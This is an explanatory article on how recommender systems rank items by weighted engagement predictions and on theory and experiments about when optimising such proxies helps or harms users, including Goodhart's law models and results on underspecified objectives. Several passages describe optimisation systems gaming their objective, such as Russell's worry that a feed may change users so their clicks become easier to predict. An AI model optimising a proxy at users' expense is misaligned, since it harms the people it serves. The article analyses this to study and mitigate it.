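# Harm and benefit from underspecified objectives in recommender systems

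## What recommender systems are told to maximise, and what is left out

A recommender system is software that picks the few items a person will see from a collection too large for anyone to look through. The items may be posts, films, songs, products, job adverts or other people's dating profiles. Unlike a search engine, a recommender usually works without a query, using records of what this person and similar people did before. Amazon launched the first widely known recommender in the late 1990s, and Netflix followed in 2000. Social networks adopted them only in the 2010s, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* recounts, but most of the debate since then has been about social network feeds.

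Someone has to define a good recommendation in terms a computer can count. The *objective* is the quantity that a company builds or tunes the system to maximise, such as clicks, minutes watched, replies or matches. Users want things like companionship, a laugh, reliable news or a job, which are much harder to define, and most of what they want is left out of the objective. Researchers and companies disagree about how often that omission hurts people and how often it turns out well.

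### From candidates to a score

Most large recommender systems follow similar steps. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) describes them using company blogs, papers by platform staff, journalism and leaks. Automated moderation removes items that break the platform's rules. A quick, rough selection then reduces the remaining items, which may number in the millions, to about 500 candidates. X, formerly Twitter, selects about 1,700, according to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026), which traces the company's published code. Slower, more precise models score each candidate for the individual user. The system sorts the candidates by score, then adjusts the order so that, for example, one author does not fill the screen.

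The scoring step is where the objective enters. For each candidate, models estimate the probability that this user will like it, reply to it, share it and so on. Any such action by a user on an item, including the time spent looking at it, counts as *engagement*. The platform multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here each p is the predicted probability of one action, each w is that action's weight, and S is the *ranking score*. *Engagement ranking* means ordering items mainly by this score.

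Suppose a recommender system scores two posts only by their likes and replies. Post A is a photograph of a friend's dog, and Post B is a complaint about cyclists.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a like = 1, a reply = 10 | Score if a like = 1, a reply = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.10 |

The complaint ranks above the dog post when a reply is worth ten likes, and below it when a reply is worth two. At a weight of three, both posts score 0.13. Users' tastes and the predictions are the same in both columns, and only the weight differs. Li and Gao (2026) draw this distinction in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, where estimating the chance of a reply is forecasting, while the weight on it is "a judgment made by the platform".

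Real weights have changed about as much as the invented ones. In the code that X released in 2023, a like counted 0.5, a repost 1 and a reply 13.5, so a reply was worth 27 likes. X published new figures in August 2026. Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, lists about 5 for a reply, still 0.5 for a like, and about 20 for copying a post's link to share it. That made a reply worth ten likes, the ratio in the table's first column of scores. Li and Gao put the new weights into a reconstruction of X's 2023 system, using posts from the 2024 US election, and the order barely changed (its rank correlation with the old order was 0.995). The dog and the cyclists would also keep their places, since a reply is worth more than three likes under both sets of weights. A simulation cannot show what happened on X itself, but this one suggests that a large change in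 weights may have little effect on the order of posts.

The full formula also includes terms unrelated to predicted actions. Thorburn and colleagues insist that no real platform optimises for engagement alone. Platforms add *quality signals*, which score an item independently of the viewer, such as by how likely it is to be clickbait. They also give negative weight to actions like asking to see fewer posts of a kind. Some platforms set the weights by hand, while others search for the combination that most improves a larger goal, such as whether people keep coming back. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop of people from seven platforms and several universities. It found no agreed method for this search, which is difficult because experiments can try only a few of the possible weightings, and records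 of ordinary use mix the effect of the ranking with differences between users.

Outsiders see even less of what a system is told to maximise. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where X's live system depends on a model, service, list or setting that is missing from the published code, and the parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. Most statements about what a platform maximises, including many confident ones, are therefore inferences.

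### Four meanings of "maximise"

Companies generally care about revenue and returning users, and perhaps some civic aims, rather than replies for their own sake. But these goals cannot guide a computer's choice of the next post, because nobody can trace one post's effect on whether a user is still around next year. Engagement, by contrast, can be measured for every post, almost at once. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay attributes engagement's popularity to its role as a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal that is hard to measure.

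Cunningham and colleagues sort a company's objectives into four levels, two of which are based on experiments. An *A/B test* is a randomised comparison of two versions of a product on live users. A *holdout* is a group of users whom the company keeps on an old version for months or years to measure long-run effects.

| Level | What the company tries to raise | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Company goal | The overall result for a team or the whole firm | Daily active users, revenue |
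| Holdout goal | The combined effect of a team's changes, against users who did not receive them, over 6 to 12 months | Change in daily active users, in items shown, in quality |
| Launch metric | The effect of one new feature in an A/B test of one to two weeks | Change in clicks, in items shown, in quality |
| Ranking weights | The score of one item for one user | Predicted chance of a click, predicted quality |

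*An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports launch metrics from A/B tests of a new ranking model, which raised time spent by 2.10% and likes, comments or reshares by 3.52%. Those gains are respectable, but they do not show that members got more out of the site, or that more of them will be using it in two years.

A ranking score, a team's targets and a company's goals can differ, so a claim about one may not hold for the others. "Facebook maximises engagement" may be true of a ranking score and false of the company. Cunningham writes in *Ranking by Engagement* that individual teams often have targets for short-run engagement, while the leadership cares most about *retention*, meaning whether users keep coming back, and would give up a good deal of engagement for a little more retention. Critics therefore can't conclude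 from a large weight on replies that the company wants users to argue, and executives can't show what the score currently rewards by citing the retention goal.

The levels can also conflict without anyone intending it. Suppose that engineers raise the weight on replies, replies go up during a two-week test, and the company launches the change. A year later, users in the holdout, who never received the change, are visiting more often than everyone else. The change has then succeeded at one level and failed at another. The table also omits *user welfare*, meaning how well off users are as distinct from what they click. The closest measure in the table is retention, which is itself a proxy.

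### Omissions and errors

An *underspecified objective* leaves out things that people care about. Suppose two posts each have a 0.03 chance of a reply, but people thank a nurse in the replies to one and insult each other in the replies to the other. If a reply is worth ten points, both posts score 0.30, because the formula has no term for what the replies say. The objective is *misspecified* when it also rewards the wrong things. If insults are easier to provoke than thanks, posts that provoke insults will tend to have higher reply probabilities, and the weight on replies will move those posts up the feed.

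Omission need not do harm. If people mostly reply to their friends, a weight on replies will bring friends' posts to the top although no engineer wrote friendship into the formula. Everything depends on how the omitted thing moves with the counted one, and on whether it goes on doing so under pressure. (Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target, is a reason to worry about the pressure.)

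A company cannot simply complete the specification either. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2023) point out in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* that a measurement rarely captures the whole of a value, so most metrics, including quality signals, are proxies. People disagree about what hate speech is, so any classifier for it must apply a definition that some of them reject. If older people read more slowly, even a simple measure such as time spent on an article will overstate how satisfied they are.

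Matching platforms, such as dating apps and job boards, have the same structure, except that the recommended person or employer can decline. A dating app might rank profiles by the chance that the user likes them, or by the chance of a match, in which both people like each other. Suppose a user has a 0.50 chance of liking Chris and a 0.20 chance of liking Dana, while Chris has a 0.04 chance of returning the like and Dana has a 0.30 chance. Chris ranks first by likes, but if the two people's choices are independent, Dana ranks first by matches, with a 0.06 chance of a match compared with 0.02 for Chris. Counting matches is probably the better objective, but it still omits whether the two people meet and whether they are glad they did. A job board that counts applications likewise omits whether anybody gets hired, and it can raise its count by sending hundreds of people to one attractive vacancy.

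### Measures of harm and benefit

In the preprint of *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) argue that a list of things to avoid does not specify what a system should select, and that anyone who rejects engagement as the objective must say what should replace it. Any replacement needs a measure of user welfare, and the available measures give conflicting results.

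The most direct measure is *stated preference*, which is what users say they want when asked. Platforms often ask about a single item, for instance whether a post was worth the user's time. Such an *item-level survey* can reveal preferences that clicks don't, because people click out of habit, without knowing what a headline leads to, or because nothing better is available. But answers depend on the wording. Platform staff at the 2024 workshop had seen marked differences between answers to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?", and they found it hard to get users to pick anything but a 4 or a 5 on a five-point scale. Some people also give the answer they think will look good.

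Economists tend to measure a platform's value in money, by asking what payment a person would accept to give it up for a month. They can then compare that amount with the value of other goods. But the amount can depend on whether other people stay on the platform. A student might demand $50 to leave an app while all her classmates stay on it, and still wish that the whole class would quit. The $50 measures what she would lose by leaving alone, so it is a poor guide to whether the app benefits her.

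Well-being questionnaires, on mood or life satisfaction, come closest to measuring what most people mean by harm, but their scores are also the hardest to change. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes in ranking typically shift such broad measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months, which is too little for ordinary experiments to detect. A small average effect is weak evidence that feeds are harmless, since an average change of 1% may be a change of 10% for one user in ten and no change for the rest.

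All of these measures concern the user. A feed also affects people who write posts, people who hear a rumour second-hand, and people who have never opened the app. Most experiments miss these effects because they assign individual users to one version or another and then measure those users.

### Compared with what?

Every claim that a recommender harms or benefits someone compares it with an alternative. The usual baselines are a *chronological feed*, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first; randomly chosen items; a bestseller list that is the same for everyone; and no platform at all. Suppose that on some agreed scale an evening with an engagement-ranked feed is worth 5 to a user, one with a chronological feed 4, one with random posts 1, and one without the platform 6. Engagement ranking then benefits her by 1 point compared with the chronological feed and by 4 compared with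 random posts, but harms her by 1 compared with no platform. For films and products, the bestseller list is a harder test than random picks, because almost anything beats random picks and recommending a film the viewer would have looked up anyway should not count as a benefit.

The same reversal appears in real data. Much of the evidence that Cunningham and colleagues collected links high engagement with low quality. Yet when researchers moved Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds in 2020, the share of views going to untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. This is probably because the ordinary feeds used quality signals as well as predicted engagement, and the users who switched lost both. The companies' ranking therefore looks protective compared with a chronological feed, but it might not compared with a version that gave quality signals more weight.

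A chronological feed also shapes what people see. Brookings' *How do recommender systems work on digital platforms?* describes how it rewards whoever posts most often and serves readers worse as the volume of posts outgrows their free time. Returning to it may not undo the effects of algorithmic ranking. In an experiment with nearly 5,000 users of X, summarised in Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026), turning on the algorithmic feed appeared to shift political opinions in a conservative direction, and the shift persisted after people returned to the chronological feed. An experiment that turns ranking off can therefore give different results from one that turns it on, even for the same feed.

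### The dispute

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the critics' case its best-known form in *Human Compatible* (2019). His general worry is that a machine pursuing a fixed objective will sacrifice whatever the objective omits, and he uses social feeds as an example already operating on a very large scale. A system rewarded for clicks can gain by serving people's tastes, but also by changing people so that their clicks are easier to predict. Other critics stress money, and a second essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute describes feeds as "optimized to be good for advertisers first and users second". *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports that Twitter users did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm chose for them. This finding supports the critics without depending on anyone's motives.

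One defence of engagement ranking is that it mostly gives people what they want. Several platforms have kept some users on chronological feeds for months or years, and those users spend less time on the platform and return less often. Cunningham reports that when companies asked users directly about "sensitive" material, such as nudity, bad language and partisan posts, the companies were often disappointed to find that users rather liked it. But Cunningham grants that the most engaging content is often clickbait, spam or misleading, and that companies have raised retention further by adding predictions of quality. If so, ranking by engagement alone does not fully meet even the companies' own goals.

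Defenders and critics disagree mainly about what a return visit shows. Defenders argue that someone who comes back every day for a year, despite having plenty of other things to do, gives better evidence of benefit than any questionnaire could. Critics reply that people also return to things that harm them, such as cigarettes. The two sides also tend to choose different baselines. Defenders compare the feed with a chronological one, while critics compare it with a feed built to serve its users, or with time spent elsewhere.

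## When raising a proxy raises the real goal: results from theory

Whether a return visit is evidence of benefit depends on why people return. Mathematical models can show which assumptions imply that more engagement leaves users better off and which imply that it leaves them worse off. They can't show how often people return for good reasons, because the users in the models are hypothetical, but researchers can check the assumptions against real feeds.

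The usual wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart had made the narrower claim that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. Taken literally, Strathern's version would imply that every recommender system is flawed, since all of them target some measure. The mathematical versions distinguish cases where raising a proxy raises the real goal from cases where it doesn't.

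### Selecting on a measure

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, start from a simple equation:

M = G + ξ

M is the measure, G is the goal, and ξ is the discrepancy between them. For a feed, M might be a post's predicted engagement and G the good that the post does its reader. The discrepancy is then everything else that makes people engage, such as a misleading headline. Optimising the measure means keeping only the items with the highest M, and optimising it harder means keeping fewer. We judge the result by the average G of the items that remain.

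Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, distinguish four outcomes as the selection gets narrower and narrower.

| Outcome | What happens to the goal |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | G rises to its maximum, and M still tells better items from worse ones among those that remain |
| Benign | G rises to its maximum, although its correlation with M among the remaining items fades to zero |
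| Weak | G stops short of its maximum |
| Strong | G falls to its minimum |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang use "strong" more loosely, for any case in which M and G become negatively correlated among the top items. Their definition is more useful for feeds, because no feed narrows its selection without limit.

The benign outcome is easiest to see when M and G follow a joint normal distribution, the two-variable version of the bell curve. The top 1% of items by M then average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean on M. Their average on G, also in standard deviations above the mean, is 2.67 times the correlation between M and G.

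| Correlation between M and G | Average G of the top 1% by M |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1.33 |
| 0.2 | +0.53 |
| 0 | 0 |
| −0.1 | −0.27 |

A correlation of 0.2 is so weak that a scatter plot of it would look like a shapeless cloud. Selecting on such a proxy still raises the goal by half a standard deviation, and selecting harder raises it further, to 0.67 standard deviations for the top 0.1%. So with bell curves, even a weak proxy can do a lot of good, and the most important thing to know about it is whether its correlation with the goal is positive or negative.

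If the discrepancy is independent of the goal, M and G always correlate positively, because G is part of M. A negative correlation requires an unusual discrepancy, one that rises by more than one point, on average, for each point that G falls. Hostile posts might produce one. If an insult lowers a post's value to its readers by one point but provokes replies that add three points to the discrepancy, G falls by one point and M rises by two. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that when the goal and the discrepancy follow bell curves, the correlation cannot be negative as long as the goal varies more than the discrepancy does.

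### Thick tails

The tail of a distribution is the part that contains its extreme values. Human height has a thin tail, as nobody is five metres tall, while wealth has a thick one, since a few people own a million times as much as others. Thick tails often follow a power law, in which extreme values become rarer only slowly as they get larger.

Suppose no post can be worth more than 1 to its reader, and most discrepancies are smaller than 1, but a few posts, such as fabricated scandals, have a discrepancy of 50. Any post with a measure above 20 then scores that high almost entirely because of its discrepancy, since G contributes at most 1. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's calculations for a case of this kind, average G first rises as the selection narrows, then falls steeply to the level it would have with no selection.

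G falls because, when the discrepancy follows a power law, items that need a larger discrepancy to clear the bar also tend to overshoot it by more. Items with a low G need larger discrepancies, so they overshoot by more and finish with the highest measures. If the discrepancy instead follows an exponential distribution, which has a thinner tail, the expected overshoot is the same wherever the bar is, and G levels off.

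For thick tails El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rule of thumb. If ρ is the correlation between measure and goal across all items, it can be counterproductive to keep a smaller fraction of them than

√(1/ρ² − 1)

With a correlation of 0.9, that means keeping at least about the top 49%. With 0.99 the limit is 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely takes a correlation of 0.99995. A feed that shows a user 10 of 500 candidates selects the top 2%, so it needs a correlation of 0.9998 under this rule. No measure of engagement is likely to track user welfare that closely. With bell curves, by contrast, a measure that correlates with the goal at 0.99 stays informative until selection narrows to about one item in 50 billion.

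The rule can overstate the danger because it assumes that the goal has an upper limit. If a few items are extraordinarily valuable, so that the goal also has a thick tail, harm begins only at a much narrower selection. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, the rule would put the limit at one item in 256, but harm begins at about one in 4 million. If the goal's tail is thicker than the discrepancy's, the measure gets better as the selection narrows. A thicker tail seems plausible for music, where a listener may love a handful of songs for life, but less plausible for headlines.

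The other reason is that "counterproductive" here means worse than a gentler selection would have been, which is a real loss but a much smaller one than the word suggests. As long as the discrepancy is independent of the goal, a better item is always at least as likely as a worse one to pass the selection threshold, so the selected items can't be worse, on average, than items picked at random.

Independence is a strong assumption, and both papers show what can happen without it. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the items with the lowest G tend to have the largest discrepancies. As the selection narrows, G falls towards zero, its minimum. A thinner tail makes G fall faster in this case, so the thickness of the tail is not enough to predict the damage. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's worst case, the discrepancy averages zero and has the same variance at every level of G. Narrowing the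 selection still drives G down without limit, because the extreme discrepancies occur among the worst items.

A recommender can create this kind of dependence by changing its users. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a user whose taste drifts towards whatever the system has already shown them. They compare 100,000 versions of a simple recommendation algorithm, which differ in how far each response moves the next recommendation. The designer's measure of satisfaction correctly reflects the user's original taste but underestimates the drift. Across all versions, it correlates strongly with true satisfaction, at 0.8. Yet the version that scores highest on the measure, at 61,099, achieves only 986 in true satisfaction, while another version achieves 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer this as an illustration and do not claim that real feeds behave this way. It does show how a test on old data can miss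 the harm, since old data come from users whom the new algorithm has not yet changed.

Majka and El-Mhamdi leave open how common thick-tailed discrepancies are in practice and call for measurements. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) are more pessimistic about general-purpose AI systems. They consider the strong outcome a plausible default for these systems, with a breaking point that nobody can locate in advance. Feeds are a more hopeful case because a company can ask users about the top-ranked items.

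### Objectives that leave things out

The models above assume the discrepancy, while *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) derives it from an underspecified objective. In this paper's model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but the machine's objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so the attributes trade off against each other.

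One of their examples is a content recommender whose designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so in the model the squares of the four attributes can add up to no more than 100. The designer puts only revenue and engagement quality into the objective, because the other two are harder to measure. The table shows how such a system changes from an invented starting point, a chronological feed that makes little money but is good for diversity and the community. It assumes no attribute can fall below zero.

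| | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Community well-being | Objective | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the incomplete objective is beneficial up to the midpoint, because the system gives up a little of what it has plenty of and gains a lot of what it lacks. Continuing to optimise it past that point does harm. The objective rises throughout, so a company that tracked only the objective would not see the harm.

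Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this pattern is general. If the optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. They also show that, under certain conditions, optimisation eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level. For this to happen, the objective must stay fixed and the machine must pursue it as far as possible. Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, as happens with diminishing returns. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough to outweigh the gains. In the table, omitted attributes cannot fall below zero, so the loss stops at 14.1.

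Feeds only partly meet these conditions. Attention is scarce, and people tire of more of the same. But objectives don't stay fixed, as X's change of weights between 2023 and 2026 shows. Optimisation is also far from complete when a system chooses among a few hundred candidates and engineers can test only a few weightings. Limited attention may not force a trade-off either. A system that predicts badly wastes its users' attention, so better predictions can raise both the counted and the omitted attributes. The room for such gains is probably greatest on a new platform, or with a new user the system knows little about.

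Some attributes can fall further than others. A feed's diversity reaches its minimum when every item is on the same topic, whereas a person's mental health can fall a long way. The theorem is therefore weak evidence that today's feeds do unlimited harm, but better evidence against keeping one objective for years while the optimisation improves.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two remedies. If the system can hold every omitted attribute constant, any gain in the objective is a real gain. Companies attempt something like this with a *guardrail metric*, a measure that must not get worse if a change is to launch, but it protects only what somebody has thought to measure. The other remedy is to keep revising the objective to contain the attributes that currently matter most, meaning those for which a little more of the scarce resource brings the most benefit. In the table those are revenue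 and engagement quality until the midpoint, when the designer should stop. This procedure guarantees improvement if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often the designer revises the objective. The designer must also know which attributes matter most at each step, and companies that knew this about user welfare would have less need for a proxy.

### Users who stay too long

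Users cannot leave in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, but a dissatisfied user of a real app can close it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain how people who can leave might still stay longer than is good for them. The platform in their model aims to benefit its users, with no interest in advertising, but it can observe only how long they stay, so it maximises that time.

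Each user in the model has an impulsive side and a forward-looking side. After each item, the impulsive side either grabs the next one at once or loses interest, and only when it has lost interest does the forward-looking side get to decide whether to leave. The forward-looking side also decides whether to open the app in the first place, and the model treats its preferences as the user's real ones. Three numbers describe the content:

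- *Value* (v) is what an item is worth, on average, while the user still wants to be there.
- *Span* (q) is the chance, after each item, that the user still wants more.
- *Moreishness* (p) is the chance that an item makes the user take another on impulse, as people do with crisps.

Suppose that the user's best alternative to the app is worth 1 for the time that one item takes. Then, for a user who opens the app,

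items per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − 1)/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the items that the user wants. The second covers the items that the user keeps consuming after losing real interest. Each of these lowers the benefit by 1, because the user could have spent the time elsewhere. Moreishness therefore lengthens the session and reduces the benefit by the same amount. The table shows the results for v = 3.

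| Span | Moreishness | Items per session | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

A session of five items can be worth 1 or 10 to the user, and the platform cannot tell which from the length alone. If the platform makes its content steadily more moreish, or harder to stop consuming, sessions will grow from two items to six. The platform will take this as a sign that users are happier, then abruptly lose them. At a moreishness of 0.81, the user's forward-looking side expects opening the app to do more harm than good, so the user stops opening it. Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey", and it would explain why people who announce that they are deleting their accounts are so often among the heaviest users.

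Some moreishness can leave users better off, because content that grips people may also be more enjoyable. Suppose that v starts at 3 and rises by 0.2 for every 0.1 of moreishness, with a span of 0.5. The user does best at a moreishness of 0.5, with sessions of three items and a net benefit of 5. The longest sessions, of about nine and a half items, come at a moreishness of 0.88, where the net benefit is zero. Session length is therefore a good guide to benefit only up to a moreishness of 0.5, after which sessions keep getting longer while the benefit falls.

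Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the feed with the longest sessions is not the best feed for users, it is either more moreish than the best feed or has a longer span and a lower value, like a series of ten instructional videos when one short video would do. If no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value, maximising session length is close to the best thing a platform can do for its users. The effect on users therefore depends more on how the content varies than on whether the platform optimises for engagement.

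The model assumes that users know how much they will gain on average from opening the app, taking their impulses into account, so they never do worse than they would by staying away. Any harm in the model is therefore only relative to a better feed. A critic who thinks social media makes people worse off than having no platform needs a model in which users misjudge how the app will affect them.

### Creators who play to the ranking

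People make posts partly to suit the ranking, so a change in the objective eventually changes what there is to rank. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model this as a game in which each creator decides how much effort to put into quality and how much into gaming tricks, such as a lurid headline. In their simplest example,

engagement = quality + gaming

benefit to the reader = quality − gaming/t + α

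cost to the creator = quality + γ × gaming

Here t is the reader's tolerance for tricks, and α is the value to the reader of a post made with no effort, relative to doing something else. The cost of gaming, γ, is between 0 and 1, so gaming is always the less costly way to raise engagement. Readers refuse any post that would leave them worse off. The platform shows each reader the most engaging post they would accept, and a creator earns 1 for being shown.

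When readers are all alike and gaming takes effort, posts with more gaming have at least as much quality as posts with less. Tricks put readers off, so a creator who adds them must add quality to compensate. A carefully researched article should then often have a sensational headline. Immorlica and colleagues look for the same pattern in a dataset in which 1,730 Twitter users answered questions about the top tweets in their feeds. They measure gaming by the tweet author's anger and quality by the number of likes. The correlation is positive but small, at 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. The test is also weak, since likes are themselves a form of engagement and angry tweets may collect them without being good.

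The model's oddest result is that making a measure harder to game can lower the quality of what people read. Suppose that α is 0 and t is 1, so that readers accept a post only if it has at least as much quality as gaming. No creator will put in more than 1 unit of effort, because being shown is worth only 1. If gaming takes no effort, a creator can put the whole unit into quality and reach a quality of 1, with an equal amount of gaming. If each unit of gaming takes 0.5 units of effort, a unit of quality and the gaming that matches it take 1.5, so the same effort produces a quality of only 0.67. Immorlica and colleagues infer that platforms might improve quality by publishing their ranking formulas, which would save creators the effort of working out how to game them.

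That advice is less reliable than the theorem behind it, which holds only under two conditions. The first is that gaming takes less effort than quality. If it took more in this example, no creator would do it, and the budget would again produce a quality of 1. A company that can make gaming harder than quality should therefore do so, since making it harder backfires only when it remains the easier option. The second condition is that all readers have the same tolerance for tricks. If they differ enough, creators serve separate groups, and average quality under engagement ranking can fall towards zero even when gaming takes no effort.

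Engagement ranking can also leave readers worse off than random recommendations. Suppose that a basic post, made with no effort and no tricks, is worth 1 to the reader, and that adding tricks takes no effort. Under random recommendations, creators gain nothing from improving posts or adding tricks, so they make basic posts and the reader gets 1. Under engagement ranking, they compete by adding tricks until the reader is barely willing to read, and the reader gets 0. Immorlica and colleagues prove that when readers have equal tolerance for tricks, random recommendations are better for them whenever basic posts have positive value. If basic posts have zero or negative value, these readers get 0 under both systems. If readers differ in tolerance, either system can be better.

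The comparison with random picks leaves out the main purpose of recommenders, which is to match posts to individual readers. Readers in this model may differ in how much clickbait they tolerate, but they all agree on which posts are good. A random post therefore suits everyone equally well, whereas on a real platform it would probably be in the wrong language or about a sport the reader doesn't follow. This objection doesn't undermine the mechanism, in which competition among creators uses up part of the benefit that ranking would otherwise bring.

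By the same mechanism, ranking by quality can produce more engagement than ranking by engagement when readers' tolerances vary widely, because it gives creators a reason to make things that more people will accept. This does not happen when readers are identical. A platform cannot observe quality directly, but Immorlica and colleagues suggest that even a noisy estimate from user surveys may be worth using.

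### Rare tastes

*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) focuses on differences in taste. In its model, a platform shows each user two items at a time. Popular items are worth 1 to everybody. Niche items are worth a lot to a few users and −1 to the rest, so their average value is zero. If one user in 100 loves them, for example, they are worth 99 to that user. The platform counts only whether the user picks something, so picking an item worth 99 counts the same as picking one worth 1.

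When devotees of niche items are rare enough, a platform maximises engagement by never showing anyone a niche item. Besbes and colleagues compare this with a mixed policy, which starts by showing one item of each kind and drops the niche items if the user seems uninterested. For a platform that gives next period's results 99% of the weight of this period's, the mixed policy lowers engagement by 0.12% and raises users' utility by 53.4%. For a platform that gives future results no weight, it lowers engagement by 10.6% and raises utility by 29.3%.

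The trade is so favourable because a user who dislikes the niche item can still pick the popular one beside it. But the size of the gain depends heavily on the model's assumptions. Nearly all of the gain goes to the devotees, and the model assumes that their enthusiasm grows in proportion to their rarity. If they liked niche items only slightly more than popular ones, there would be little to gain. Still, the example shows how an objective can do badly without rewarding anything bad. Users here click on items they like, and the loss arises because clicks don't record how much they like them.

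### Rival platforms

In *Addictive Platform Design*, Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues (2026) find that a rival with a better feed can win over users whom engagement ranking serves poorly, but only when enough users understand how a feed affects them. In their model, an established platform and a new entrant each choose how much harmful content to show, where "harmful" means that it lowers users' well-being but keeps them on the platform longer. The established platform has an advantage, however small, that makes it more attractive when the feeds are the same. Rational users, unlike naive ones, take the harm into account when choosing a platform.

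If few users are rational, the established platform shows as much harmful content as it can and keeps only the naive users. The rational users move to the entrant. Since they have no better alternative, the entrant can add harmful content until they gain nothing from being there. In this case, helping the entrant compete, for instance by making data portable, benefits only the entrant. Users are always better off when they all join the established platform than when they split between the two, because the established platform can keep rational users only by limiting harmful content.

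Competition can even be worse than monopoly when the established platform has a large advantage and an intermediate share of users are rational. A monopolist would moderate its feed to keep the rational users. With a rival in the market, the established platform would have to moderate further, so it gives up on most of them and exploits the rest. Competition helps once the rational share is large. Campaigns that raise users' awareness of the harm reduce harmful content on both platforms, but may also leave the established platform with the whole market.

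Banchio and colleagues build the conflict between engagement and well-being into their definition of harmful content, so their model can't be used to estimate how much of a real feed fits that definition. It adds a group that Kleinberg and colleagues leave out, people who would be better off without the platform but stay anyway.

### What to measure

A single correlation between engagement and user welfare across all items is enough to judge a proxy only if both are roughly normally distributed. Otherwise, researchers need to check the top-ranked items separately, because those are the ones users see. They could survey users about only those items and check whether users still rate the higher-scoring ones better. They could also count how often an item has an enormous score even though the people who saw it call it worthless, which would give some idea of how heavy-tailed the discrepancy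 between score and welfare is.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest comparing changes to the product as well as items. If changes that raise engagement also tend to raise survey scores, the company can keep using engagement as a guide. If those changes tend to lower survey scores, it should rely on engagement less. This requires far fewer survey responses than using surveys to rank every item.

Session length can also be informative when a survey at the end asks people what they got out of the session. In the model, the user in the earlier table with a span of 0.5 and a moreishness of 0.75 gets an average value of about 2.2 from three-item sessions and about −1.5 from ten-item sessions. For the user with a span of 0.8 and no moreishness, every further item adds 2. Satisfaction that rises with session length and then falls is therefore a sign of valuable but moreish content. Companies can also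 ask people how long they meant to stay and compare the answer with how long they stayed, but eliminating the difference shouldn't be their only goal, since it would also disappear if people stopped visiting.

A platform can find some useful signs of moreishness without a survey. Longer sessions with fewer active users suggest moreishness, whereas growth in both suggests real improvement. A prompt to take a break is a small experiment that gives the user's forward-looking side a chance to decide. If many people leave as soon as they see one, they probably didn't want to be there. Autoplay removes that chance, so if it lengthens sessions of celebrity gossip much more than sessions of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.

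The creator game is a reason to measure what people post before and after a change that applies to everyone, because a test on a small group of readers leaves creators' incentives unchanged. Besbes and colleagues' result is a reason to ask users how much they liked an item, as well as whether they liked it.

Retention, the measure that company leaders trust most, is the hardest to interpret. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user who keeps coming back must be gaining something, because anyone who expected to lose would have quit, but in Banchio and colleagues' model, naive users keep coming back to a feed that harms them. The models differ in whether users can foresee how the platform will affect them. Researchers can test whether real users foresee this by asking them how they expect to feel after using the platform and then how they do feel. Banchio and colleagues cite a 2014 study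 in which people expected Facebook to improve their mood, but it made them feel worse.

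## Experiments that switch engagement ranking off

The most direct way to find out how a ranking affects people is to turn it off for a randomly chosen group and compare them with everyone else. Facebook ran such an experiment before outside researchers could. People used the site less with a chronological feed, and according to Platformer's *How the chronological feed is making a comeback*, the drop grew the longer they stayed on it.

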